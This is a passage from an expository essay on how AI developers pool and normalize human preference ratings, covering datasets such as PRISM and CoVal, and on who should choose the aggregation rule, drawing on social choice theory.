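The error variance falls as someone rates more answers, so w moves toward 1. Raj's figures for PRISM imply that w for the offset is about 0.56 after 6 ratings and 0.91 after 50. Suppose participants on average rate a typical answer 60, but one participant's own ratings suggest she would rate it 80. The method would set her offset as if she rated it about 71 after 6 ratings, and about 78 after 50.

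Shrinkage makes a difference when ratings are few. It does better than one shared scale from 5 ratings per participant onward, though worse with 3, while separate scales match the shared scale only at about 20. The 8.6% improvement over the shared scale fell to 7.6% when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.9% when he held out whole conversations. The improvement was 9.7% on a separate dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful answers were.

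This compromise can hurt unusual participants. Raj reports that shrinkage helped about 72% of participants and hurt about 28%. If someone has rated few answers and uses the scale oddly, shrinkage pulls them toward everyone else. He recommends checking the effect on minority raters if rare, extreme views matter to the decision.

Demographic traits did little to explain the offsets and slopes. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After he corrected for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offsets remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. This fits Benjamin and colleagues' finding that people's scale habits vary mostly within demographic groups.

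Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes, which affect how much influence each person has, reduced it by 0.7%. The offsets helped even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone usually gives high ratings is useful whatever they are rating. The study therefore gives strong evidence that some participants rate more generously than others, but much weaker evidence that it is worthwhile to correct for how widely they spread their ratings.

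A fitted slope also can't show whether someone feels more strongly or only marks higher. Raj says the slopes on PRISM vary mainly because participants' values differ, not because their ratings are noisy, though he leaves the details of that analysis to files released with the paper. If he is right, a developer who divided by the slopes would be removing differences in what people want, not correcting a measurement error.

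A developer could ask Tom calibration questions to help tell habit from opinion, such as rating the darkness of a few circles or the quality of a few answers that differ only in plain factual errors. If he compresses those ratings as well, his narrow spread on other answers is probably at least partly habit. But she would need many such questions to estimate his stretcher well, since the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Benjamin and colleagues got a standard error of 0.27 from 18 questions, and halving it would take about 72 questions.

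### Why better predictions can't settle the weights

Multiplying all of Tom's utilities by four changes none of his choices, so a model in which he cares four times as much predicts exactly the same choices. More data on what people choose therefore can't determine the right weights.

Raj proves a version of this for reward models with positive slopes. In his data, the model picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs, whether it used one shared scale or the shrunken individual scales. His method improved predictions of people's ratings but not of their choices.

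Actions that take effort don't show whether one person feels more strongly than another. Tom leaves his job if his dissatisfaction outweighs the trouble of finding another one. If both were four times as large, he would leave at the same moment. Inconsistent choices help compare people's strength of feeling only if the developer assumes that everyone's random errors are equally large.

Calibration questions avoid part of this difficulty because they compare people's responses to something outside them, such as a circle that everyone sees. To calibrate ratings of feelings this way, a researcher would need an experience that she knew was equally good for two people, but to know that, she would already have to compare their feelings. Benjamin and colleagues say that even after their adjustment, economists who want to compare the welfare of groups must assume that the adjusted ratings measure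 the right thing on the right scale, and must make a normative assumption about how to combine people's welfare.

Suppose a model could predict every future rating and choice by Ana, Carl and Ben without error. One developer adds up the predicted ratings and prefers answer A to answer D, by 190 to 114. Another applies min-max rescaling to the same predictions and prefers D to A, by 1.50 to 1.00. Since both developers use the same perfect predictions, none of the three people's future ratings or choices could show which developer gave them the right weights.

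## What AI datasets and public consultations have done with their ratings

Anyone who pools ratings has to decide how much each participant should count, because the ratings themselves don't determine it. Only some AI projects have explained their decision. PRISM, the dataset behind Raj's analysis, is the best documented, and its creators tested more than one transform on it.

### PRISM: raw scores, standardized scores and ranks

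For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom talked to chatbots in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, although the team asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

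Kirk and colleagues hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Hiding it also makes it less likely that someone who stayed near the middle was deliberately casting a weaker vote. They preferred scores to simple comparisons partly because scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because one can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. They accepted that scores are harder to compare between people.

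In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues imagine an optimist who scores two answers 75 and 70 and a pessimist who scores them 5 and 20, and who both keep scoring this way in every conversation. The researchers think one should standardize each participant's scores or convert them to ranks if the pessimist merely uses the slider differently. But the pessimist may come from a community that all the models serve badly, and normalization would then erase the evidence of that. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

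Their example mostly concerns the step in standardization that subtracts each person's average score, whereas Ines and Tom differ in the number the developer divides by. Subtraction makes everyone's average zero, so a developer who looked only at standardized scores would never learn that one group finds every model poor.

The dataset has only 40 cases in which two or more participants sent the same message and received exactly the same answer. Their highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. Eight people, for example, typed "hello" and got "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Deep differences in values are unlikely to explain this. When one participant received the same answer from two models, the two scores typically differed by 1 point, and by 5.8 on average, though this may overstate people's consistency because identical answers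 side by side are easy to score alike. These cases are few and many are greetings, but they suggest that people start from different places on the slider. They don't show whether people also differ in how widely they spread their scores.

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models in several ways. The table uses Kendall's tau to compare some of these rankings with the ranking by average raw score. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

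| Method | Kendall's tau with the raw-score ranking |
|---|---|
| Average of each participant's standardized scores | 1.0 |
| Average rank among the answers shown together | 0.8 |
| Average share of pairwise contests won | 0.7 |

Of the 210 pairs of models, standardization reversed at most five, while using ranks reversed between 16 and 26. These counts are inexact because the figures are rounded to one decimal place. The models that moved were mostly in the middle of the table, and those at the top and bottom mostly kept their places.

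Standardizing hardly mattered here, for two reasons. Hundreds of people scored each model, and rating habits cancel out in a large group unless they are related to what people prefer. The software also picked the models at random, so no model got mainly generous participants. But a ranking averages each model's scores over more than a thousand conversations, while a reward model learns from individual answers, most of which only one person scored, so averaging does much less to remove the effect of rating habits. Kirk and colleagues did not test how normalization affects reward learning, and they encourage others to study it.

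The choice of participants changed the ranking more than standardization did. Among people in Asia, one of the Llama models ranked seven places below its overall position, and among people in the US, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places below. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the regional groups are smaller.

### A tie threshold brings spread back in

For its main ranking, the team turned the scores into wins and losses and applied a method called Pairwise Rank Centrality, rather than averaging raw or standardized scores. In this method, a hypothetical person has a favorite model and repeatedly meets a randomly chosen challenger. Each time, they switch to the challenger with a probability equal to the share of contests it wins against the favorite. A model's score is the share of time it spends as the favorite in the long run.

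To remove noise, Kirk and colleagues treated scores within 5 points of each other as a tie, which they recorded as one win for each side. Like discarding pairs with small gaps, this makes the results depend partly on the sizes of the scores again, as they acknowledge.

In the worked example, a threshold of 5 leaves Ana and Carl with five decisive comparisons each out of six, and Ben with only two. Without the threshold, C comes first, beating each of the other answers by two participants to one. D comes first when the threshold is applied. Ana's 2-point and Ben's 4-point preferences for C over D become ties, while Carl's 10-point preference for D still counts. If Ben is a cautious rater with firm views, the threshold discards his judgment on most of the comparisons.

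The threshold made a modest difference on PRISM itself. Kirk and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 25, and every pair of resulting rankings had a tau of at least 0.8. They recommend a threshold between 5 and 10, based on how differently participants scored identical answers.

### Votes that can't express intensity

Public consultations can avoid the problem of spread by not asking for numbers. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. Someone who considers a principle essential casts the same vote as someone who mildly likes it.

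Nobody can gain influence on Polis by using extreme numbers, but some people's votes still separate the statements more than others' do. Suppose two participants vote on the same 20 statements, and the developer counts each "agree" as one point. A participant who agrees with all 20 adds a point to every total, which leaves the gaps between statements unchanged, while one who agrees with ten changes the gap in 100 of the 190 pairs.

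Standardizing the votes would not simply fix this, because it would give more weight to objections from people who rarely object. A third participant who rejects one statement out of 20 has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for the second participant, who rejects half. After standardization, the third participant's "disagree" would lower that statement relative to the others by 2.3 times as much as each "disagree" from the second. That may be reasonable if a rare objection is a serious one, but the votes contain no evidence that it is.

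### Asking people how much they care

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey that collected both rankings and ratings from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on matters where people might reasonably want different behavior from an AI. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria OpenAI supplied, and wrote their own criteria.

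OpenAI compared people's views with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighted participants in that figure. If every ranking counted equally, someone who reviewed 20 prompts had four times the weight of someone who reviewed 5. The announcement also gives no scale for the criteria and no rule for combining their scores.

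OpenAI tried two approaches to finding possible changes to the Spec. In the first, a model proposed changes, and the team kept those that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read through people's preferences and wrote proposals. The second approach has no formula to normalize, and a participant's influence depends on how strongly their comments strike the researcher. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy and practical constraints, and rejected some.

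Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the missing details about the criteria, along with the data, in *CoVal*. Participants rated six supplied criteria per prompt from −10 to 10. A positive number meant that a chatbot's answer should meet the criterion, and a negative one that it shouldn't. The team interprets the size of the number as how much the participant cares, which is the influence reading described earlier.

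The team scores a chatbot's answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the highest achievable total. The weight of a criterion is

(average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

Hitzig and colleagues describe no adjustment for how widely each participant spreads their ratings, nor do they discuss whether to make one. Suppose Ines uses the whole scale and Tom stays between −2 and 2. If she gives a criterion 10 and he gives it −2, the average is 4 and an answer gets credit for meeting it, although each gave the most extreme rating they ever use. Whether that result is right depends on why Tom avoids large numbers.

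The number of raters can matter even more than spread. The team included the fourth root of the number of raters to give widely rated criteria more weight, with diminishing returns. But nobody else saw the criteria that a participant wrote, so each of these has only one rater. A participant who writes a criterion and rates it 10 gives it a weight of 10. If 16 people rate a supplied criterion, the fourth root is 2, so their average has to reach 5 to give it the same weight. With 16 raters, each point from one participant adds only one eighth to the weight of a shared criterion, compared with 1 for a criterion they wrote themselves, so people who wrote criteria had much more influence per point than people who only rated them.

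### Normalizing a scale with a meaningful zero

A developer who wanted to correct for spread in CoVal could not simply standardize the ratings. Suppose a participant rates three criteria 8, 6 and 4, meaning that the chatbot should do all three things. Subtracting the mean leaves 2, 0 and −2, so a chatbot would lose points for doing the third thing, even though the participant wanted it. Min-max rescaling would turn the ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, so the third thing would earn no points. It would also turn every negative rating, which signals an objection, into zero or a positive number.

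The subtraction canceled out when everyone rated the same answers, but it doesn't here because one chatbot answer can meet more criteria than another. Adding one point to every criterion favors answers that meet more of them.

The developer could instead divide each participant's ratings by the largest absolute value among them. This keeps wishes distinct from objections and gives everyone's strongest rating the same size. But a participant who rated all six criteria 1 would then count as much as one who rated them all 10. When participants are explicitly asked how much they care, the developer needs a strong reason to override the first participant's answer, such as evidence that they use small numbers for everything.

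### Two CoVal scores that nearly agree

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the criteria, CoVal-core. With the help of language models and human reviewers, they rewrote the criteria so that all were positive and merged those with the same meaning. For each prompt, they kept up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. An answer's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. People's ratings help decide which criteria are kept, but have no further effect on the weights.

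The team tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Under either version, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The full version matched the group's overall ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core version matched it on 76%. The two versions agreed on about 90% of pairs.

This suggests that the exact weights made little difference to how well the scores predicted the ranking. However, the new answers were rewrites of the one the group had originally ranked highest, which left less room for the two versions to differ. More importantly, the team built the group's ranking by averaging the positions people gave each answer (a Borda count), so a score that gave proper weight to a few people's intense preferences could do worse on this test.

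Hitzig and colleagues write that there is "no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences". They point out that aggregation rules differ in how sensitive they are to strong preferences held by a few people. They released the raw data partly so that others could try different rules.

### Willingness to pay, divided by spread

Money seems a better unit than a slider because people already use it to compare unlike things. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) wanted to know which improvements to chatbot answers matter most, since ordinary comparisons count a corrected medical error and a corrected typo as one win each. They paid five labelers to judge over 25,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, the labelers chose the better answer and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the worse one or, for some pairs, how much the improvement was worth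 relative to a reference improvement.

They propose dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by any positive constant doesn't change how it ranks chatbots. But the theorem applies only when the whole function is multiplied by one constant, and their method uses a different constant for each labeler.

They see no problem because, according to a footnote, they are optimizing a single preference, the developer's, rather than combining different people's preferences. On this view, the labelers are like five instruments that measure the same quantity in different units, and division converts their readings to a common unit.

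Even on that view, the method requires the labelers to have judged similar material. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data. If one labeler happened to get more medical questions, their amounts would vary more for a good reason, and dividing by the standard deviation would give those questions too little weight. It also matters whether the labelers shared one preference. On a small set of pairs that several labelers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

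Now suppose that the labelers are members of the public and the developer wants to respect what each of them wants. She has to choose between two chatbots:

| | Prefers | Would pay | Standard deviation of their amounts | Amount after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | First chatbot | $6 | $4 | 1.5 |
| Tom | Second chatbot | $2 | $1 | 2 |

The first chatbot wins by $4 on the original amounts, but the second wins by 0.5 after division. A change of units would multiply everyone's amounts by the same constant, which could not reverse the result. The division reversed it by making each of Tom's dollars count as much as four of Ines's.

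That might be an improvement. Ines may offer more only because she is richer, and few people would want a public consultation to weigh participants by wealth. But she may also care more, and dividing by her standard deviation removes both differences. It also loses the main attraction of using money, the natural calibration between labelers that Whitfill and Slocum say it offers, because a dollar from one labeler no longer counts the same as a dollar from another.

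They recognize that they might have normalized the labelers' amounts wrongly, so they plotted all the normalized amounts together and found one peak and few extreme values. This is weak reassurance, because once every labeler has the same standard deviation, their amounts will usually form a single peak whether the labelers originally cared equally or one cared ten times as much as another.

Their experiments support asking for amounts. In one, they chose between two chatbots that differed on only three prompts, using either the labelers' comparisons or their stated amounts. They then asked labelers which chatbot they preferred overall. The choice based on amounts matched the labelers' preference in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for the choice based on comparisons. They had piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller. This is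 evidence that the amounts contain useful information about which improvements matter, but the experiment does not test whether two people's amounts belong on the same scale, because it has no independent measure of how much more one person cares than another.

### Choices that changed trained models

Rankings of existing chatbots show only part of the effect of a pooling rule, because training can magnify small differences. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on the same ratings processed in different ways. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

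The team compared the original five-point scale with versions that merged the ratings into three points, or into two with the neutral ratings removed. It also compared five ways of handling disagreement between people who rated the same answer. The table shows how much the toxicity of a model's answers changed relative to the untrained model, combined over seven models. Lower numbers mean less toxicity.

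| What the team varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| | Keep only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| | Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point scale, and keeping every rating reduced it by 53% more than majority voting. Models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The choice of scale and the choice to keep every rating could be mistaken for data cleaning, but they affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from women or men.

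The two-point scale has an effect like normalization, since a participant who always chooses the extremes counts the same as one who always chooses the milder options. Ali and colleagues' results suggest that treating strong and mild ratings equally discards something useful for training. But the two-point version also has fewer ratings, because the team removed the neutral ones. A lack of data may also be the main reason that keeping only answers with full agreement had a small effect, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, leaving about 260. It doesn't explain the gap between averaging and majority voting as easily, because neither method needs to discard an answer unless a vote is tied. Unlike majority voting, averaging also lets strong ratings pull the result further.

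Ali and colleagues' experiment shows that pooling rules can change a model's behavior considerably, but the rule that produced the least toxicity didn't necessarily give participants the right influence. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A rule could do well on this measure by ignoring any participants who found blunt answers acceptable.

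None of the versions rescaled each participant's ratings separately, so the results don't show how min-max rescaling or standardization would have affected the trained models. Each participant gave only five ratings for each quality, so their range or standard deviation would have depended heavily on which five answers they saw.

### Removing people instead of rescaling them

Excluding a participant is the most extreme way to change their weight. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers tend to change when people are asked again.

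Standardization gives a participant who moves the slider at random the same say as everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking for inconsistent answers, for example by repeating a question later or rewording it. They would exclude or give less weight to answers that appear to have no preference behind them, but keep real disagreements.

They examined PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any annotators might have changed some verdicts, but the team reports that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so a larger group would not have averaged it out.

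These effects look much larger than the effect of standardizing scores in Kirk and colleagues' ranking, partly because the two tasks use ratings differently. If removing some annotators lowered every average by 13 points, a ranking would stay the same, but prompts near the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" could change labels. A developer who uses ratings to label answers therefore has to worry about generous and harsh participants even when everyone has rated the same things.

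## Who should choose the transform

An analyst who has seen the ratings from Ana, Carl and Ben can make any of the four answers win. A wins under raw averaging, B under min-max rescaling, C under the rank transform and D under standardization, and she can give a respectable reason for using each method. So it matters who chooses the method and what that person knows when choosing it.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) considers AI systems that are supposed to follow society's combined ethical views. Their designers must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). People can use a collective process to reconsider these decisions later, but the designers' original decisions determine how that process works. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got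 the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by deferring to the public, and can at most impose fewer of their own views.

Baum thinks measurement requires ethical choices too, so this argument applies even if we call normalization a repair to measurement. He cites a review of 41 studies on how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The estimated discount rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in procedure, so whoever picks the procedure may decide how much weight an AI system gives the future. If designers pick the procedure whose results they think are better, they are making the kind of ethical judgment they had hoped to leave to society.

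Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to add an explicit aggregation rule to training, because fitting one reward model to everybody's data combines their preferences in an opaque way. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known ways of combining rankings each put a different option first. They discuss at length who should provide feedback, but they don't say who should choose the rule. When nobody states the rule, whoever writes the code ends up choosing it, and Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment often combines people's views only implicitly or indirectly.

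### Four candidates

The developer's analysts know the data best. They know which participants skipped answers, how many answers are near-copies, and how many people moved the slider by only a point or two. These facts affect which transform is sensible, and an outsider could easily miss them.

But the analysts can also see which answer wins. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct people's feedback for quirks of behavior, and whether someone could abuse such corrections to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". Suppose the company wants A to win because it is the cheapest kind of answer to produce. Its analysts can say that raw averaging respects each participant's use of the slider. If the company preferred D, they could say that standardization gives everyone an equal say. Both arguments have merit, so an analyst could favor the convenient one without noticing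 any bias.

Outside statisticians or an oversight body have no product to protect, and they could catch technical mistakes, such as calculating someone's range from too few ratings. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper by Seth Baum, recommends using both ethics and governance against people who try to manipulate such a process. Ethics is needed to judge which manipulations are bad, and governance is needed to act against them. An oversight body could help with the governance.

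An outside body's statistical training would help less with the ethics. Halpern and colleagues point out that different ways of collecting and combining feedback encode different normative objectives. A statistician can calculate that standardization gives Carl six and a half times Ana's weight per point, but not whether he should have it. Baum's 2020 paper describes a harder case, in which people hold "sacred" values that they refuse to trade off against anything. A rule that limits every view to some finite strength misrepresents these people, but a rule without that limit can't settle a conflict between two of them. An outside body also has to get its data, and perhaps its fees, from the developer.

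The participants have a claim to choose the transform because it decides how much each of them counts. Baum calls this the procedural justification for consulting society, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". But participants who know the ratings can see which method suits them. Ana would choose raw averaging, Carl standardization and Ben the rank transform. Participants are also only some of the people affected, and a thousand survey respondents have no obvious right to settle how a chatbot used by millions should weigh opinions unless they represent the other users well. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on research into selecting citizens' assemblies, though a representative group would still have to agree on a method.

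The last candidate is the authority that commissions the consultation, provided it chooses the rule before anyone collects ratings. It knows the consultation's purpose, so it can say whether normalization is meant to measure how much people care or to give them equal say. Others can hold it to that choice, and there are no results yet to influence it.

The authority may still be able to guess who will gain. If it knew the US survey by Benjamin and colleagues, for example, it could expect raw averaging to help unemployed, unmarried and secular people. The authority is also not always independent. OpenAI ran its *Collective alignment* survey and decided which proposed changes to accept. Fixing the rule early would limit what such a company could do with the results, but the company would still choose the rule.

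### When participants vote on the method

If participants vote on the transform, they need a method for counting that vote. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proposed a consistency test for this situation. A voting rule is self-selective if a society that uses it to choose among voting rules chooses that same rule.

To apply the test, we need to know what people think of the rules. Koray assumes that they care only about what each rule would choose. So suppose Ana, Carl and Ben each give a rule the same rating they gave the answer it picks. Ana rates raw averaging 100 because it picks A, and min-max rescaling 85 because it picks B.

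| Method used to count the vote | Winner with all four methods on the ballot | Methods that would beat it one-on-one |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averaging | Raw averaging | None |
| Min-max rescaling | Min-max rescaling | Standardization, rank transform |
| Standardization | Standardization | Rank transform |
| Rank transform | Rank transform | None |

When all four methods are on the ballot, each one wins if it is used to count the votes, so the result only confirms the organizers' choice of counting method. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives a similar example with 19 voters, in which four common voting rules each choose a different option and each rule selects itself.

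The result changes when the ballot has only two methods, because the majority then wins under any of the three transforms. Carl and Ben both prefer C to B, so min-max rescaling loses to the rank transform even when the organizers use min-max rescaling to count the votes. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore decide whether min-max rescaling is chosen.

If people reuse their old ratings, raw averaging would pass the test with any set of ratings, because each method's total equals the total of the answer it picks, and raw averaging picks the answer with the highest total. But if Ben stretches his ratings to 0, 25, 100 and 50 when he rates the methods, raw averaging selects min-max rescaling rather than itself. Passing the test also doesn't show that a method is fair, since a rule that always counted Ana's ratings a hundred times would pass for the same reason.

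Koray's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, treat all options alike, and choose any option that everyone ranks first. Such a rule is self-selective for every set of preferences and against every possible set of rival rules only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's favorite always wins.

*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that this remains true even if the rule is compared with only one rival at a time. In the paper's example of how the Borda count can fail, three voters rank four options x, y, z, w, and two rank them y, z, w, x. The Borda count chooses y, by 12 points to 9 for x. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, chooses x. If the five voters then use the Borda count to decide between these two rules, it selects plurality, because three of them prefer the rule that gives them x.

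The same paper finds an exception for cases where one option would win a majority vote against each of the others. If society faces only such cases, the rule that picks this option is self-selective, and it is the only self-selective rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and respects unanimity. In the worked example, it would choose C. This is a strong argument for majority rule if we have only rankings, but someone who thinks the size of a preference should count has little reason to accept it.

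Koray and Slinko think the original test is too strict because it compares a rule with alternatives that no society would consider. They suppose instead that a constitution excludes some rules beforehand, such as those that can choose an option when everyone prefers another. Some rules other than dictatorships then pass. For a developer, this would mean agreeing on a short list of acceptable transforms before the vote. That makes the problem more manageable, but someone still has to write the list. Koray and Slinko also mention work by Nicolas Houy, who assumes that people value rules for their own sake. Ana might support equal say even though it means losing answer A, and a test based only on outcomes would not account for that.

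Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask when a society would keep the voting rule it already has. They study yes-or-no votes in which a change passes if the number of supporters reaches a threshold, and the threshold can itself be changed by a vote. A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold would get enough votes to replace it under the current one. Voters don't yet know which changes will come up, but each knows how likely they are to support one.

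In one of their examples, the first three of five voters each have a 1/2 chance of supporting a change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth a 3/16 chance. Their favorite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. No threshold is stable:

- At 1, everyone wants to raise it, and at 5, everyone wants to lower it.
- At 2, the fourth and fifth voters want to raise it to 3, and two votes are enough.
- At 3, the first three voters want to lower it to 2, and three votes are enough.
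- At 4, the first four voters want to lower it to 3, and four votes are enough.

The society can therefore switch between 2 and 3 forever. The example also shows that people can have a stake in the rules before they know what they will vote on. People who usually want change prefer a low threshold, just as participants who know they stay near the middle of a slider have a reason to prefer normalization.

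Barbera and Jackson's remedy is to use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. Majority rule that only a unanimous vote can change is always stable, because at least one voter opposes raising the threshold and at least one opposes lowering it. Their proof doesn't cover ratings, but a developer could similarly require unanimity to replace the transform. In the worked example, all four methods would then be stable, because any switch would give at least one participant a worse answer. Whoever chose the first method would therefore decide which one stayed in use. Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which rules last, not which are best.

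Some countries have put such a choice to voters. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* describes three referendums. About 67% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation in 1918, about 54% of New Zealand's voters replaced first-past-the-post in 1993, and about 68% of British voters kept it in 2011. Barbera and Jackson add that in 2000, 53.4% of California voters lowered the majority required for certain school measures from two thirds to 55%. This change needed only a simple majority, so a group too small to pass a school measure under either rule could still change the rule.

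These cases show that the public can make such decisions, and that in practice the regress stops at a rule people already accept, usually a majority vote between two options. We can't tell from the vote totals whether people voted for the rule that helped them. Barbera and Jackson suggest checking this in the US Senate by using senators' past votes to estimate how often each supports change. If their theory is right, senators who support change more often than their colleagues should oppose proposals to raise the majority required to end a debate.

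### Limiting the chooser's freedom

The developer can also make it matter less who chooses the transform. The simplest way is to publish the transform before collecting ratings, so that nobody can choose it to get a particular winner. Besides the formula, the published plan should cover what happens to participants who rate everything the same, which ratings are used to calculate each person's range or standard deviation, whether there is a minimum divisor, and who may be excluded. Leaving any of these open could give the analysts enough freedom to change a close result.

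The disadvantage of choosing a transform before seeing the ratings is that it may not suit them. For instance, half the participants might use only three points on the scale. One solution is to let the analysts examine the ratings with random codes in place of the answers' names. They could then see ties, gaps and spreads, but not which answer a change of transform would help. The analysts would also have to work without seeing the answers' wording, and they might still guess which answer is which from a distinctive pattern of ratings.

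Publishing the raw ratings and code, as the CoVal team has done with its data, lets others recalculate the result. This discourages the developer from choosing a transform it couldn't defend in public. Publishing works less well after the developer has trained a model, because a critic who finds a better transform can't easily retrain the model. Detailed ratings may also reveal who some participants are, even without their names.

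Reporting the result under every defensible transform avoids having to choose one, but which results look certain depends on which transforms are included. In the worked example, the four methods don't all agree on the order of any of the six pairs of answers. If the developer leaves out raw averaging, the other three methods all put A last, so they agree on the three pairs that include A. She could then report that A's last place is "robust", although A comes first under raw averaging. She should publish the list of transforms in advance, with reasons for any omissions.

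A report can contain several results, but ordinary training needs one set of rewards. The developer could train only on comparisons that come out the same way under every listed method. In the worked example, that would leave her with no comparisons, or with three if she dropped raw averaging. Collecting more ratings might not help, because people may disagree.

Even an analyst who uses a single transform can report more than the winner. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

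That count is weaker evidence of distinct cultural views than it may seem. Participants accepted about 65% of the answers overall. If each judgment were random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support, almost the same as the 79% in the study. Evidence that the discarded answers reflect real differences in outlook would have to come from the participants' written reasons. The study does show how much a list of winners can exaggerate a lead. Answers labeled A won on 57 prompts and those labeled C on 14, but A answers had majority support on 79 prompts and C answers on 73.

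The developer can also tell participants how she will treat the spread of their ratings. If Tom knows that she will average the raw ratings and still keeps his near the middle of the scale, he can't complain that she misled him.

But participants who understand the rule can also exploit it. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 10 and two others give it a 6. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by reporting a 0. The median would be 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues explain that with a median, nobody can gain by misreporting if all they want is to bring the group's rating closer to their own.

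That guarantee doesn't apply to choosing a winner among several answers. In the worked example, D has the highest median. If Ben keeps his 58 for C and rates the other three answers 0, the medians become 40, 49, 50 and 0, and his favorite, C, wins. Telling people about the rule won't make them rate honestly, but it is still fairer than letting only the well informed exploit it.

### Giving everyone a budget of points

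Another remedy is to give every participant the same number of points and let them divide the points among the questions. Suppose Ines and Tom each have 100 points for two questions. Ines puts 80 on the first and 20 on the second, while Tom does the opposite. Each has four times the other's influence over the question they gave 80 points. Nobody has to work out whether a narrow spread of ratings was a habit or a mild preference, because Tom chose where his influence would go.

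The budget shows which question matters more to Tom, but not whether he cares as much as Ines about the two together. It gives them equal influence overall because the organizers decided it should. The organizers also decide which questions share a budget. If they add a third question that matters a lot to Ines and not at all to Tom, she has to move points to it from the other two, and Tom gains influence over those two.

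The organizers also have to decide how to measure spending. Suppose four participants are choosing among five principles for a chatbot. One wants only the first principle, while the other three want the remaining four equally. The organizers could require each person's points to add up to 100. Or they could require the squares of the points to add up to 10,000, so that giving a principle 50 points uses 2,500 of the budget.

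| | Points add up to 100 | Squares add up to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First participant gives the first principle | 100 | 100 |
| Each of the others gives each remaining principle | 25 | 50 |
| Total for the first principle | **100** | 100 |
| Total for each remaining principle | 75 | **150** |

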